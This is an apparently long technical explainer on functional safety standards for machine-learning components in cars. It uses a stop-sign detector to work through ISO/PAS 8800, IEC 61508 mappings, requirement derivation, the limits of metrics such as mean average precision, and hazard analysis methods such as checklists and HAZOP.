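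At each stage, developers choose the desirable properties, break them down into topics, select methods for each topic, and set criteria for accepting the results. The car example assigns the property of domain shift, where pictures on the road differ from those in training, to both the training and output stages. For the stop-sign detector, a training topic could be weather. The method could be to count fogged signs at various distances, and the criterion could be a minimum number at each distance. At the output stage, the team could add a monitor that compares each camera picture with the training data, and set a limit on how many unfamiliar pictures it may miss.

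The team must then argue that its criteria agree with a risk criterion that is not specific to AI, such as reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. This is the hard part, because a team can easily check that it has at least 5,000 fogged signs but would struggle to show that 5,000 makes the car safe enough and 4,000 does not.

### IEC 61508-3 row by row

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables in IEC 61508-3 and comments on how each technique applies to AI. Its nineteen tables mostly repeat one entry, "Applicable to AI technology elements as well", without giving reasons. The more informative entries separate the trained model from the libraries that run it:

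| Technique | Result for AI | Comment in Annex A |
|---|---|---|
| Error detecting codes | Applies | None |
| Regression validation after a change | Applies | None |
| Fault detection | Applies with changes | Check for shifts in the input, new kinds of object and changed rules |
| Impact analysis | Applies with changes | Consider the setting in which the model will work, and plan for foreseeable events that could require a change |
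| Limit on module size | Applies with changes | Limit the network's nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Tracing system safety requirements to software | Sometimes fails for the model | It is hard to define every case of "pedestrian", such as a person in a wheelchair |
| Coding standards | Mostly fail for the model | Usable for libraries, "very difficult" for models |
| Formal proof | Mostly fails | Possible for portions of the code, hardly for the whole application |
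| Stateless software design | Fails | "Not appropriate for AI technology elements" |

Stateless design is the only technique the annex rejects outright. This is puzzling because stateless software keeps no memory of earlier inputs, and a detector that examines each picture separately fits that description well.

Some techniques can still be applied to machine learning but are much less useful there. For the most critical software, IEC 61508 recommends tests that run every statement and every branch of the code. Neural networks typically have no branching statements, so one clear picture of a stop sign may run nearly all of a stop-sign detector's code. A team could then reach almost 100% coverage without testing the detector in fog, rain or darkness. The committee concedes that these measures are less informative for a model than for traditional code, and that covering the range of possible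 inputs can be difficult.

Annex A is much more favourable than the 2017 comparison, where about 40% of the techniques failed, in large part because the two groups examined different things. Salay and colleagues considered only techniques for software units and asked whether they worked on a trained model. Annex A includes techniques for architecture, testing and maintenance, and often counts a technique as usable if it works on the surrounding code. A note also limits the annex to Class I elements. Its many "applicable" entries are therefore better evidence that the techniques work on the libraries in the stop-sign detector than on the network itself.

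The committee gives no verdict on the entry "artificial intelligence – fault correction", saying only that the requirement is under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3.

### Where the two lifecycles do not line up

The committee behind TR 5469 recommends starting with an ordinary functional safety lifecycle and adapting it to AI, because the level of safety a system needs does not depend on whether it contains AI. Annex D helps with this by matching the IEC 61508 phases to the processes in ISO/IEC 5338, a lifecycle standard for AI systems. These rows show the main difficulties:

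| IEC 61508 phase | ISO/IEC 5338 processes |
|---|---|
| Hazard and risk analysis | Risk management |
| Software safety requirements specification | Stakeholder needs and requirements definition; system analysis |
| Software design and development | Knowledge acquisition; AI data engineering; implementation |
| System safety validation | Validation; continuous validation |
| Overall operation, maintenance and repair | Operation; maintenance |

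IEC 61508 defines phases with required inputs, activities and outputs, whereas ISO/IEC 5338 defines processes that a team can run at several points. For example, the process for defining stakeholder needs and requirements is matched to six phases. A team therefore cannot treat a safety phase as complete just because it has run the matching AI process once.

Hazard analysis has only a general counterpart in machine learning, risk management, which can also cover business risks. A team can complete risk management without producing a list of hazardous events with severity ratings, so the team still needs the hazard analysis from the safety standard.

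Data work appears under software design and development, after the software requirements. That order suits conventional software, but choosing training pictures is part of specifying the detector, so the team is still setting requirements in a phase meant to implement fixed ones. A practical remedy is to write requirements for the pictures before collecting them, and to review the finished dataset against the hazard log.

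The table in Annex D lists continuous validation, which checks a model repeatedly as conditions change, beside validation of the electronic system but not beside operation. A team that followed the table literally could stop these checks at release, just when the detector begins to encounter new roads and weather. The table also has no row for IEC 61508's phase on other risk reduction measures, such as physical barriers. The mapping is useful as an index to the two standards, but it is incomplete as a project plan.

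### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. Its scope excludes hazard and risk analysis, which vehicle-level standards cover, mainly ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers therefore write the HARA row for the missed stop sign before applying ISO/PAS 8800 to the detector, which keeps system hazards separate from AI hazards.

Inside the AI system, the work depends on why the output is wrong:

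| Problem | Example | Where the guidance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| System hazard | Car enters junction without stopping | Vehicle-level analysis, outside ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Malfunction | A memory fault changes some of the detector's weights | ISO 26262 clauses, tailored or extended for AI |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector misses signs in fog because it trained on too few of them | ISO 21448 concepts, extended for AI |

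The memory fault and the thin training set can both lead to the same missed sign, so one HARA row may need measures of both kinds. Some causes are harder to classify. If a labeller skips a faint sign, the cause is a human mistake, as with a systematic software fault. But the finished detector runs as built and still performs badly, which looks like a functional insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model to help engineers trace insufficiencies to their sources.

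ISO/PAS 8800 covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. ISO 21448 is for functions that need awareness of their surroundings, such as emergency braking. ISO did not explicitly adopt the classes and usage levels of TR 5469 in ISO/PAS 8800, but describes the guidance as relevant to uses at levels A1, A2 and C, leaving out the B levels. By ISO's description, the specification's scope includes no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so a carmaker whose AI tool writes braking software has to find guidance elsewhere. The clause on development tools does not cover this case, because it deals with software for building AI models.

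ISO considered it impossible to write detailed requirements that would make every AI system acceptably safe, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Instead, each project must build an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This lets developers choose methods that suit a stop-sign detector. It also makes assessment harder than it would be with a table of techniques, because the assessor must judge whether the argument is convincing as well as whether the team has done the listed work.

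Two annexes cover the problems that Salay and colleagues raised. One is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, and the other discusses how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks. Engineers need a way to define a unit before they can know where to apply the unit-level techniques.

### The standards still in preparation

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. The original proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, argued that industry had difficulty adopting AI because the general functional safety standards did not fully cover it. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

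The series has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design, develop or verify safety functions, which would include a tool that writes braking software. The project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, says that developers should use the requirements together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product.

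Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026, the latest stage on record for that part. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears before TS 22440, it will refer developers of Class II components to requirements they cannot yet use.

ISO also decided on 10 February 2026 to revise its car specification, ISO/PAS 8800. In March it abandoned a proposal for a separate specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. It has since moved towards a series of full international standards, beginning with definitions and concepts in *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*. Work on a companion report with use cases began on 2 June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

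Another project, led by experts from China and the United States, aims to give carmakers measurable targets. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state media report, the standards researcher Li Bo gives a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident per 10,000 operating hours. The project would divide that rate among AI subsystems in different driving scenarios. The rate is ten times the upper limit for dangerous failures at SIL 1, so it presumably includes failures that aren't dangerous. Dividing it will be difficult, because a share for the stop-sign detector is meaningful only if engineers can estimate the detector's error rate on real roads, which depends partly on how often it will encounter fog.

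## From a vehicle hazard to a requirement on a learned component

The HARA row for the missed stop sign ends in the safety goal that the car shall not enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping first. That goal is too general for the people who train the detector, who need to know how many signs it may miss, from what distance and in what weather. ISO/PAS 8800 offers a way to derive such numbers from the goal, using a causal model of how a learned component contributes to unsafe behaviour.

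### The causal chain

The chain begins with a root cause. Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar on managing requirements, list three kinds: problems with the data, problems with the design of the model, and gaps in the requirements. In the foggy stop sign example, the training pictures may include too few signs in fog, the network may shrink each picture until a distant sign covers only a few pixels, or the requirements may not cover fog.

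The root cause leaves the model with a functional insufficiency, such as low scores for faint signs. Under a triggering condition such as fog, the detector then makes an AI error by failing to detect a stop sign in a video frame. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed* (2025), a blog post by the certifier UL Solutions, describes another triggering condition, an animal on the road of a kind missing from the training data.

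An AI error does not always affect what the car does. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a similar chain with a post-processing step after the model. For example, software can compare the detector's output with a second calculation, or suppress the output when an image is unlike anything in the training data. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if this step does not compensate for it well enough to prevent an unsafe action.

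*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) separates conditions that affect what the sensors receive from those that affect whether anyone gets hurt. An obstacle's colour can affect the camera image but not the harm, so training images should cover different colours. Road friction belongs in the calculation of braking distances because it affects the harm but not the image.

Engineers derive requirements by reading the chain backwards, from the bottom of this table to the top:

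| Link | Foggy stop sign | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Few training pictures show signs in fog | A minimum number of fogged signs in the dataset |
| Functional insufficiency | The model gives faint signs low scores | A minimum performance at each level of fog |
| Triggering condition | The car drives into fog | A limit on the fog in which the car may drive itself |
| AI error | The detector reports no sign in a run of frames | A limit on how often such runs occur |
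| Unsafe vehicle behaviour | The car enters the junction without stopping | The safety goal from the HARA |

Mickle and Nelson stress that each requirement needs a justification as well as a link to its source. A team has to show that the requirement on fogged pictures helps to prevent the missed stop, which is much harder than recording a link between the two.

Relating the car's behaviour to the detector's errors is difficult because a single bad frame rarely matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a car can make up for a brief lapse in braking by braking harder afterwards, but not for a long one. They therefore describe dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time a detector misses an obstacle during an approach. Engineers use a model of the car and the road to look for the weakest precondition of the unsafe behaviour, which is the most general pattern of errors sufficient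 to cause it. They then set an upper limit on how often that pattern may occur.

### Three safety requirements for a stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) goes through the derivation for a road-sign detector. The example, published by BSI, the British standards body, covers functional insufficiencies but not hardware faults. A pre-processing step receives pictures from the car's camera and can reject those that are too dark or noisy. The detector draws a box around each sign it finds and names the sign. Its output goes into a database that tracks objects over time, and a decision component uses the database to control the car.

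The derivation starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the car is expected to encounter over that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. For example, if the car encounters 100 signs and may miss one, the limit is 1%.

Hawkins gives neither number, and the source of the first is unclear. The use case attributes it to an analysis in line with ISO 26262, but a HARA produces an ASIL, which is not a rate of missed signs. ISO 21448 is a more natural source because, as Burton explains, it calls for quantitative acceptance criteria, which engineers then have to divide among subsystems such as perception. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the AI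 component. The framework disputes this assumption for Level 3 systems, which drive the car but may ask a person to take over.

The next step is from signs to frames. The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches, so the system's architect can specify how many frames with a detection the car needs before it can respond safely. The distance depends on the car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

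| | Requirement on the detector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres | The car needs time to stop without braking hard |
| SR2 | Do not detect a stop sign where there is none, with a limit of 99% per frame | Needless braking can cause rear-end collisions |
| SR3 | Place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position | The sign may apply only to traffic on another road |

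Eighty metres is a plausible distance because a car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop within it from about 79 km/h if it recognises the sign in the first frame. The permissible speed would be lower on a wet or icy road, or with a delay before braking.

The SR2 requirement that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" is ambiguous. It could mean that the component must report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one, or that it must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, which would make a false sign at 98% acceptable. The first reading is more likely, but even that is a loose limit for a single frame. At ten frames a second, an error rate of 1% produces 360 false detections an hour, so the decision component has to ignore nearly all of them.

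### Why 95% of frames may not mean 95% of signs

Hawkins does not show how the 95% in SR1 follows from the permissible number of missed signs. A simple calculation shows that it can't follow without an assumption about how errors are distributed.

Suppose the car meets 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles and the camera takes 50 frames of each sign from within 80 metres. SR1 allows the detector to miss the sign in 5% of these 5,000 frames, or 250.

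If the errors are independent, a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. The probability of missing the same sign in all 50 frames is then 0.05⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶, so no fleet would ever miss a sign this way. But the 250 errors could instead all fall on five signs, with 50 misses each. The detector would still be right in 4,750 of the 5,000 frames and meet SR1 exactly, but the car would drive past those five stop signs without stopping.

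The result is worse if the decision component needs several detections before it acts:

| Detections the car needs | Misses that lose a sign | Signs lost per 1,000 miles, independent errors | Signs lost per 1,000 miles, worst clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 50 | Practically 0 | 5 |
| 10 of 50 | 41 | Practically 0 | 6 |
| 40 of 50 | 11 | 0.003 | 22 |

Frames that come too late for the car to brake in time are also of little use. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 32 metres to stop, so it must recognise the sign in the first 48 metres, which is about 30 of the 50 frames. If the errors all fall in those early frames, 250 of them are enough to delay braking at eight signs. The car might still stop in time by braking harder, but the early frames are likely to contain many errors because distant signs are small and faint.

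Real errors probably fall between the two extremes, and Hawkins reports no measurement of how strongly they cluster. Independence is very hard to defend because neighbouring frames show the same sign in the same fog, often behind the same branch, and a trained model usually gives similar outputs for similar pictures.

One remedy is to limit runs of errors as well as the average error rate. Burton suggests setting a maximum number of successive errors, or requiring errors to be equally distributed across types of input. Mickle and Nelson give the example of requiring the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row to be below 10⁻⁶ per hour. They add that the possible inputs may be too complex for a team to calculate such a probability, and they combine the number with a qualitative requirement to show that the tests include sufficiently varied pedestrians.

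For stop signs, it would be simpler to count signs instead of frames. A requirement could say that the detector must report at least 999 of 1,000 signs in three consecutive frames before the car comes within 40 metres of the sign. The numbers are illustrative, but the requirement counts signs, as does the rate of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The team would have to test the detector on complete approaches to signs, since separate pictures do not show whether errors occur in consecutive frames.

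Engineers can also assign some of the safety requirements to another component. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates the charge in a car's battery. They added a simple non-AI monitor that uses voltage and temperature and can block the model's output to prevent the battery from overheating uncontrollably. The model keeps some safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene for every way the model can fail. The stored map of stop signs has the same limitation because it may not include newly installed signs.

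### What an average precision of 0.90 leaves open

Hawkins next converts the three safety requirements into a form that suits training and testing. The first machine learning requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The metric combines several simpler ones:

- **Intersection over union (IoU)** compares the detector's box with the correct one. It is the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1. Testers set a minimum, often 0.5, for counting a detection as correct.
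- **Precision** is the share of reported signs that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of real signs that the detector reports.
- **Average precision** summarises precision and recall over all score thresholds. Plotting precision against recall as the threshold falls gives a curve, and average precision is the area under it.
- **Mean average precision (mAP)** is the mean over several classes of object, and in some versions also over several IoU minimums.

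MLR1 applies to one class, so the mean average precision is the average precision for stop signs unless the team uses several IoU minimums. The score depends on the IoU minimum, which Hawkins does not specify.

The composite is convenient for comparing models, but a detector can reach 0.90 and still violate each of the three requirements it replaces.

**Missed signs (SR1).** Suppose a detector finds the sign in 90% of frames with no false alarms, and never finds it in the other 10%, however low the threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 after that, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It passes MLR1 but misses the sign in twice as many frames as SR1 allows. If the missed frames cluster as before, the car drives past ten signs in 1,000 miles.

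**False signs (SR2).** Suppose the test set has 5,000 frames with a stop sign and 5,000 without. The detector finds 4,750 of the signs and also reports a false sign in 250 of the empty frames, always with a lower score than the real ones. Its average precision is 0.95, because the false signs enter the precision-recall curve only after all 4,750 real ones. A requirement on average precision does not fix the threshold. If the team sets a low threshold to be sure of catching faint signs, the car will receive false signs in 5% of empty frames, which is five times the limit in SR2 on the more likely reading.

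**Position (SR3).** SR3 limits the error in the sign's estimated position on the road, in metres, but IoU only measures overlap in the image. Suppose the detector's box is 5% too narrow and 5% too short. Its IoU is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, a very good match. But if the software judges distance from the sign's apparent size, it will place a sign that is 40 metres away at about 42.1 metres. The error of 2.1 metres is well over the limit of 1.2 metres.

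Hawkins recognises that the threshold of 0.90 needs justification. For the position requirement, the use case proposes showing that any IoU poor enough to violate the mAP limit also violates the distance limit. This would show that the mAP limit is not needlessly strict. The safety argument needs the converse, that every position error over 1.2 metres also violates the mAP limit. The box in the example above is a counterexample. A safer approach would be to use mAP to choose between models, then test the chosen model against SR1, SR2 and SR3 separately, at the threshold it will use on the road.

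### Fog, rain and the pictures to collect

The second machine learning requirement, MLR2, is that the detector must reach the same mAP over stated ranges of conditions:

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

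If the team calculates mAP once for all conditions and 5% of the frames with signs come from thick fog, a detector could miss every sign in those frames and still score 0.95, provided it finds all the others without false alarms. MLR2 prevents this only if the detector has to pass in thick fog separately.

From the two machine learning requirements, Hawkins derives requirements on the data, and checks them against a set of about 52,000 pictures from German roads with 43 classes of sign:

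| | Data requirement | What the team found or did |
|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Pictures represent those from the car's own camera | The camera was different but had comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2 | All signs are ones found on UK roads | The team removed pictures with irrelevant German signs |
| DR3 | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers received training, and the team checked a random sample |
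| DR4 | Each sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
| DR5 | The data include every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | There was too little heavy rain, so the team added artificial pictures |

Some of these checks are weaker than the requirements. Removing German signs satisfies DR2, but DR4 also requires examples of any British signs missing from the German pictures. Using comparable cameras is not enough to ensure that DR1 is met. Germans drive on the right, so roadside signs will often appear on the opposite side of the picture from where they would in Britain.

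DR5 is very hard to meet because the six conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. A balanced set of 52,000 pictures has only about 1,200 for each of the 43 classes, too few to show each class in every combination. Some combinations may be impossible in practice, and the team can create others artificially. Hawkins uses simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, with random checks on the AI's pictures. This leaves open how closely the artificial weather resembles real weather.

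The team starts from a network that had already worked in an automated truck and trains many candidate models. It keeps those that meet MLR1 and MLR2, then selects a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other candidate has fewer misses without more false alarms, or fewer false alarms without more misses. Several candidates can be Pareto-optimal, and choosing among them requires judging how much worse it is to miss a sign than to brake for one that isn't there. Hawkins wants developers to record that judgement in a log.

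People outside the development team then build a separate verification set with extra pictures at the extremes of each range. It includes combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The selected model keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5, where haze is simulated fog.

That result is hard to interpret because Hawkins does not convert the haze scale into metres of visibility or into the low, medium and high fog of MLR2. The detector is meant to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but the use case has no measurement of human drivers for comparison. If 0.5 on the haze scale is thinner than "high" fog, the detector meets MLR2 in only part of the fog range it covers. ISO/PAS 8800 then requires the team to report the limitation to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. They might restrict the car to thinner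 fog, which would change the ODD and reopen the hazard log.

### From a QM row to nine AI requirements

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, start from a hazard table that seems to require no safety work. They analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while they remain responsible for the car. A learned component helps decide whether the car is on such a road. The hazard is that the car offers the feature on a similar road nearby, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

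Abbaspour and colleagues rate the hazard in their HARA as S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The sum is 6, so the result is QM. They then rate the same hazard under ISO 21448, where the screening leaves out exposure. Because severity and controllability are both above zero, the team has to assess the remaining risk. For their example, they assume that this risk is too high and write a requirement for the car to use diverse sensing methods to confirm that it is inside its ODD.

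The QM rating already depended on an uncertain estimate of controllability. The paper points out that drivers may not know which roads the feature is designed for. If fewer than 90% of them could prevent the collision, controllability would become C3 and the same row would be ASIL A.

From the sensing requirement, the team derives nine AI safety requirements by considering desirable properties of the model, a safety analysis, known insufficiencies, and measures inside and outside the car. Here are four of them:

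| Source | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% with GPS errors of 5 metres, moderate camera noise and light to moderate bad weather |
| Reliability | At least 99% of classifications are correct under nominal conditions, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Safety analysis | If confidence that the car is inside its ODD falls below 0.80, the car alerts the driver and starts to slow down within 100 milliseconds |
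| Measures outside the car | The car updates its map data at least every 24 hours |

This adds to the stop-sign case by showing that a team cannot use the ASIL alone to decide which learned components need AI safety requirements, since a QM component can still have a dangerous insufficiency. It also produces more requirements for the car in operation, such as what to do when a sensor fails or a map is out of date. Hawkins covers the training data in much more detail, while none of the nine requirements sets a target for it.

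Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept and did not test its thresholds. The reliability requirement has the same problem as the figure of 95% of frames. The component calculates its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a classification, an accuracy of 99% permits 1,800 errors in that time, while the second half of the requirement permits one. The two limits could be compatible if "false classification" means an error that lasts after the software has filtered out brief ones, but the requirement does not define the term.

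The paper proposes checking the requirements against a risk target for the whole car, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the thresholds if tests show too much risk. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. To meet that example target, the driver and the car's other safeguards would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 false classifications from becoming undesired events.

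Raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, one of the adjustments they suggest, reduces risk only if the confidence score falls when the component is likely to be wrong. Burton includes this among the properties to specify for a model, giving the example that about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. None of the nine requirements covers this property, so a component that reports high confidence when it is wrong about the road could pass the 0.80 check and still offer the driver the feature.

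## Filling the table from lists, guide words and failure modes

Hawkins could write requirements for fog because fog was already on the list of conditions. A team with an empty hazard table first has to think of such conditions. Engineers can start from a checklist, from guide words such as "no" and "too little", or from the ways each step of a process can go wrong. These methods are older than modern machine learning, and several groups have adapted them to learned components since 2022.

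### Twenty-four AI hazards, sorted by phase

AI Hazard Management, the framework by Schnitzer and colleagues, starts from a checklist of 24 AI hazards found in publications on safety, ethics, security and other fields. Each hazard has three tags:

- **Phase** tells the team when to deal with it.
- **Mode** determines how. Developers can measure a technical hazard such as overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to its training data. For a socio-technical hazard such as discrimination, they also need human judgement about social values. A procedural hazard is a mistake in how people work, and there is no metric for it.
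- **Level** determines who should act. The developer handles most hazards at the "system" level, which here means the AI software and not the whole car. Hazards at the "application" level involve hardware or surroundings as well, so domain experts have to help.

Eight of the hazards belong to more than one phase, so they appear in several rows of this table:

| Phase | Only in this phase | Shared with other phases | Total |
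|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | None | ODD, degree of automation, performance requirements, documentation, transparency to users, hardware requirements, model design | 7 |
| Data collection and preparation | Untrustworthy source, discriminatory bias, privacy, wrong labels, poisoning, unrepresentative data, synthetic data, data splitting | ODD, documentation, understanding of the data | 11 |
| Modelling | Over- and underfitting, explainability, corner cases, robustness, uncertainty | Performance requirements, documentation, understanding of the data, model design | 9 |
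| Evaluation and deployment | Operational data that differ from the test data | ODD, degree of automation, performance requirements, transparency, hardware requirements | 6 |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Data drift, concept drift | ODD, degree of automation, performance requirements, transparency, hardware requirements | 7 |

In poisoning, an attacker slips malicious examples into the training data. Data drift is a change in the inputs after release, while concept drift is a change in the correct output for a given input.

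Eight entries belong only to the data phase, five only to modelling, two only to monitoring, and one only to evaluation and deployment. This spread mostly reflects what researchers had written about and what one industrial project needed. Schnitzer and colleagues compiled this first version around that project, which used a deep neural network. Each entry also counts once however often the hazard occurs, so the counts are not evidence that half of all single-phase hazards come from data.

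The list has few entries on what happens after release. Both monitoring entries describe changes in the world, and neither covers the case where nobody on the team reviews the missed signs.

All seven scoping entries are procedural. At that stage a team has no measurements and can rely only on colleagues to read each other's documents critically.

### From the checklist to rows in a worksheet

A team runs the same process in every phase, starting by filtering the list of hazards twice. The team first keeps only the hazards tagged for that phase, which in the data phase leaves 11 of the 24. Data scientists and domain experts then strike out any that are irrelevant to their project, giving a written reason for each decision.

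For each remaining hazard, the team chooses a metric and an acceptance criterion. Where no metric exists, the person responsible writes down what they did and why, and a second person checks it. If the result is unacceptable, the team treats the hazard and assesses it again. Here are three rows for the stop-sign detector, with illustrative criteria:

| AI hazard | Why it is relevant | Assessment and criterion | Treatment if it fails |
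|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels (technical) | Faint signs are easy to skip | A second person labels 500 foggy pictures again; at most 1% of signs lack a box | Relabel all foggy pictures |
| Data splitting (procedural) | Frames from one drive look alike | A colleague reads the record of the split; no drive is in both the training and test data | Split by drive and retrain |
| Robustness (technical) | Rain leaves drops on the lens | Test with simulated drops; recall falls by at most two percentage points | Train with such pictures |

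Treatments can interfere with each other. Training for robustness may lower the model's overall performance, so the team has to recheck criteria it has already met. If the team cannot meet a criterion, it must warn the developer and add safeguards elsewhere, such as the stored map of stop signs.

Schnitzer and colleagues want criteria to reflect the consequences of an error, which are worse in medical diagnosis than in sorting job applications. But their process has no step for tracing an AI hazard to a system hazard. To justify a criterion such as 1% of missing boxes, a carmaker would have to add a column linking each row to the HARA.

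### Four hours of interviews about a power grid

The paper's example is a tool that detects high-impedance ground faults, in which a small current leaks from a power line into the ground. These faults can start wildfires, and even specialists find them hard to identify. A neural network classifies voltage and current measurements and alerts a person, who decides what to do.

The project team did not use the framework during development. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated its use by interviewing the lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions, four hours in total. They describe the result for four of the 24 hazards:

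| AI hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory bias | Excluded, because the data contain only voltages and currents |
| Lack of robustness | Relevant for noisy measurements but not for deliberate attacks; the team would test on simulated disturbances |
| Too little transparency | Relevant; a dashboard shows the operator the data behind each alarm |
| Data drift | Relevant; the team would compare new measurements with the training data at regular intervals |

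The interviews suggest that people who know a project well can work through the process in an afternoon or two, but they provide no evidence that the tool became safer. The paper gives no test results or maximum acceptable loss of performance, and it mentions retraining only as something the team would do if the results were bad. No one checked which hazards the same experts would have named without the list. The case illustrates how the framework would be used but doesn't show that it is effective, although Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that it does.

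Bias may also have been excluded too quickly. In discussing data drift, the paper notes that grids differ in size, location and climate, so the tool may not work equally well everywhere. If most of the training data came from modern city grids, the tool could miss more faults in poor rural districts, even though none of the measurements are about people.

### Guide words for labelling and training

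A checklist contains only hazards that somebody has already described. Guide words help analysts find others. They come from hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1970s. A team of specialists divides the plant into nodes, for example a pipe between two tanks, and combines the attributes of each node with a fixed set of guide words. Combining "no" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow", and the team then looks for its causes, consequences and possible remedies.

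Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted the method to systems with learned components and called the result HILLS. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object detector. They analyse it at three levels:

| Level | Nodes | Sample row |
|---|---|---|
| System | User, hardware, data transmission | No data from the camera → erratic path → add acoustic guidance |
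| ML lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, preprocessing, settings for training, deployment | Wrong label → low accuracy → check the labels |
| Inner ML | Layers of the network, or blocks of layers | Imprecise features → wrong outputs → use more layers |

Deviations at the two lower levels are "latent hazards" because they cannot cause an accident directly. Most of them are AI hazards in the sense used here.

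Some of the old guide words needed new meanings. In a chemical plant, "less" could mean too little water, but in the ML lifecycle it means too little data. "Part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has changed) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

Their sample rows for labelling use "wrong" and "incapable". In both cases the latent hazard is low accuracy, caused by a labeller's mistake or by incomplete data. More guide words give more specific rows for the stop-sign detector:

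| Guide word | Deviation in labelling | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nobody draws a box around a faint sign | The detector learns to treat faint signs as background |
| Wrong | A labeller names a stop sign "give way" | The car slows down but does not stop |
| Part of | The box covers only the half of the sign that a branch leaves visible | The car misjudges the sign's distance |
| More | A labeller draws a box around a stop sign on an advertisement | The car brakes for the advertisement |
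| Incapable | The fog is so thick that nobody can tell whether there is a sign | The team discards the picture, and the dataset loses its thickest fog |

A team gets causes for both HARA rows (missing a sign and detecting one that is not there) from this one node. The "incapable" row is easy to overlook because discarding an unreadable picture seems like good practice.

The inner level is less helpful. Its rows connect "wrong outputs" to causes such as an unsuitable kernel size (the size of the patch that a network layer examines at once). This is reasonable advice on tuning, but "wrong outputs" could mean any mistake, so the row does not help explain why the detector misses signs in fog. Qi and colleagues let teams skip this level if they have already dealt with every hazard at the other two.

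Qi and colleagues also try to link the levels through shared guide words. If the vehicle takes "no action" and the lifecycle analysis contains "no localisation", the team should check whether the two are causally related. For the stop sign, this works when "no label" leads to "no detection" and then to "no stop". It fails when the loss function puts *more* weight on false alarms, because the result is still "no detection" and the guide words don't match. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective, and that their approach works only if the experts happen to pick identical ones. They sketch an alternative using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability for each link, but its probabilities are illustrative and real ones would depend on expert judgement.

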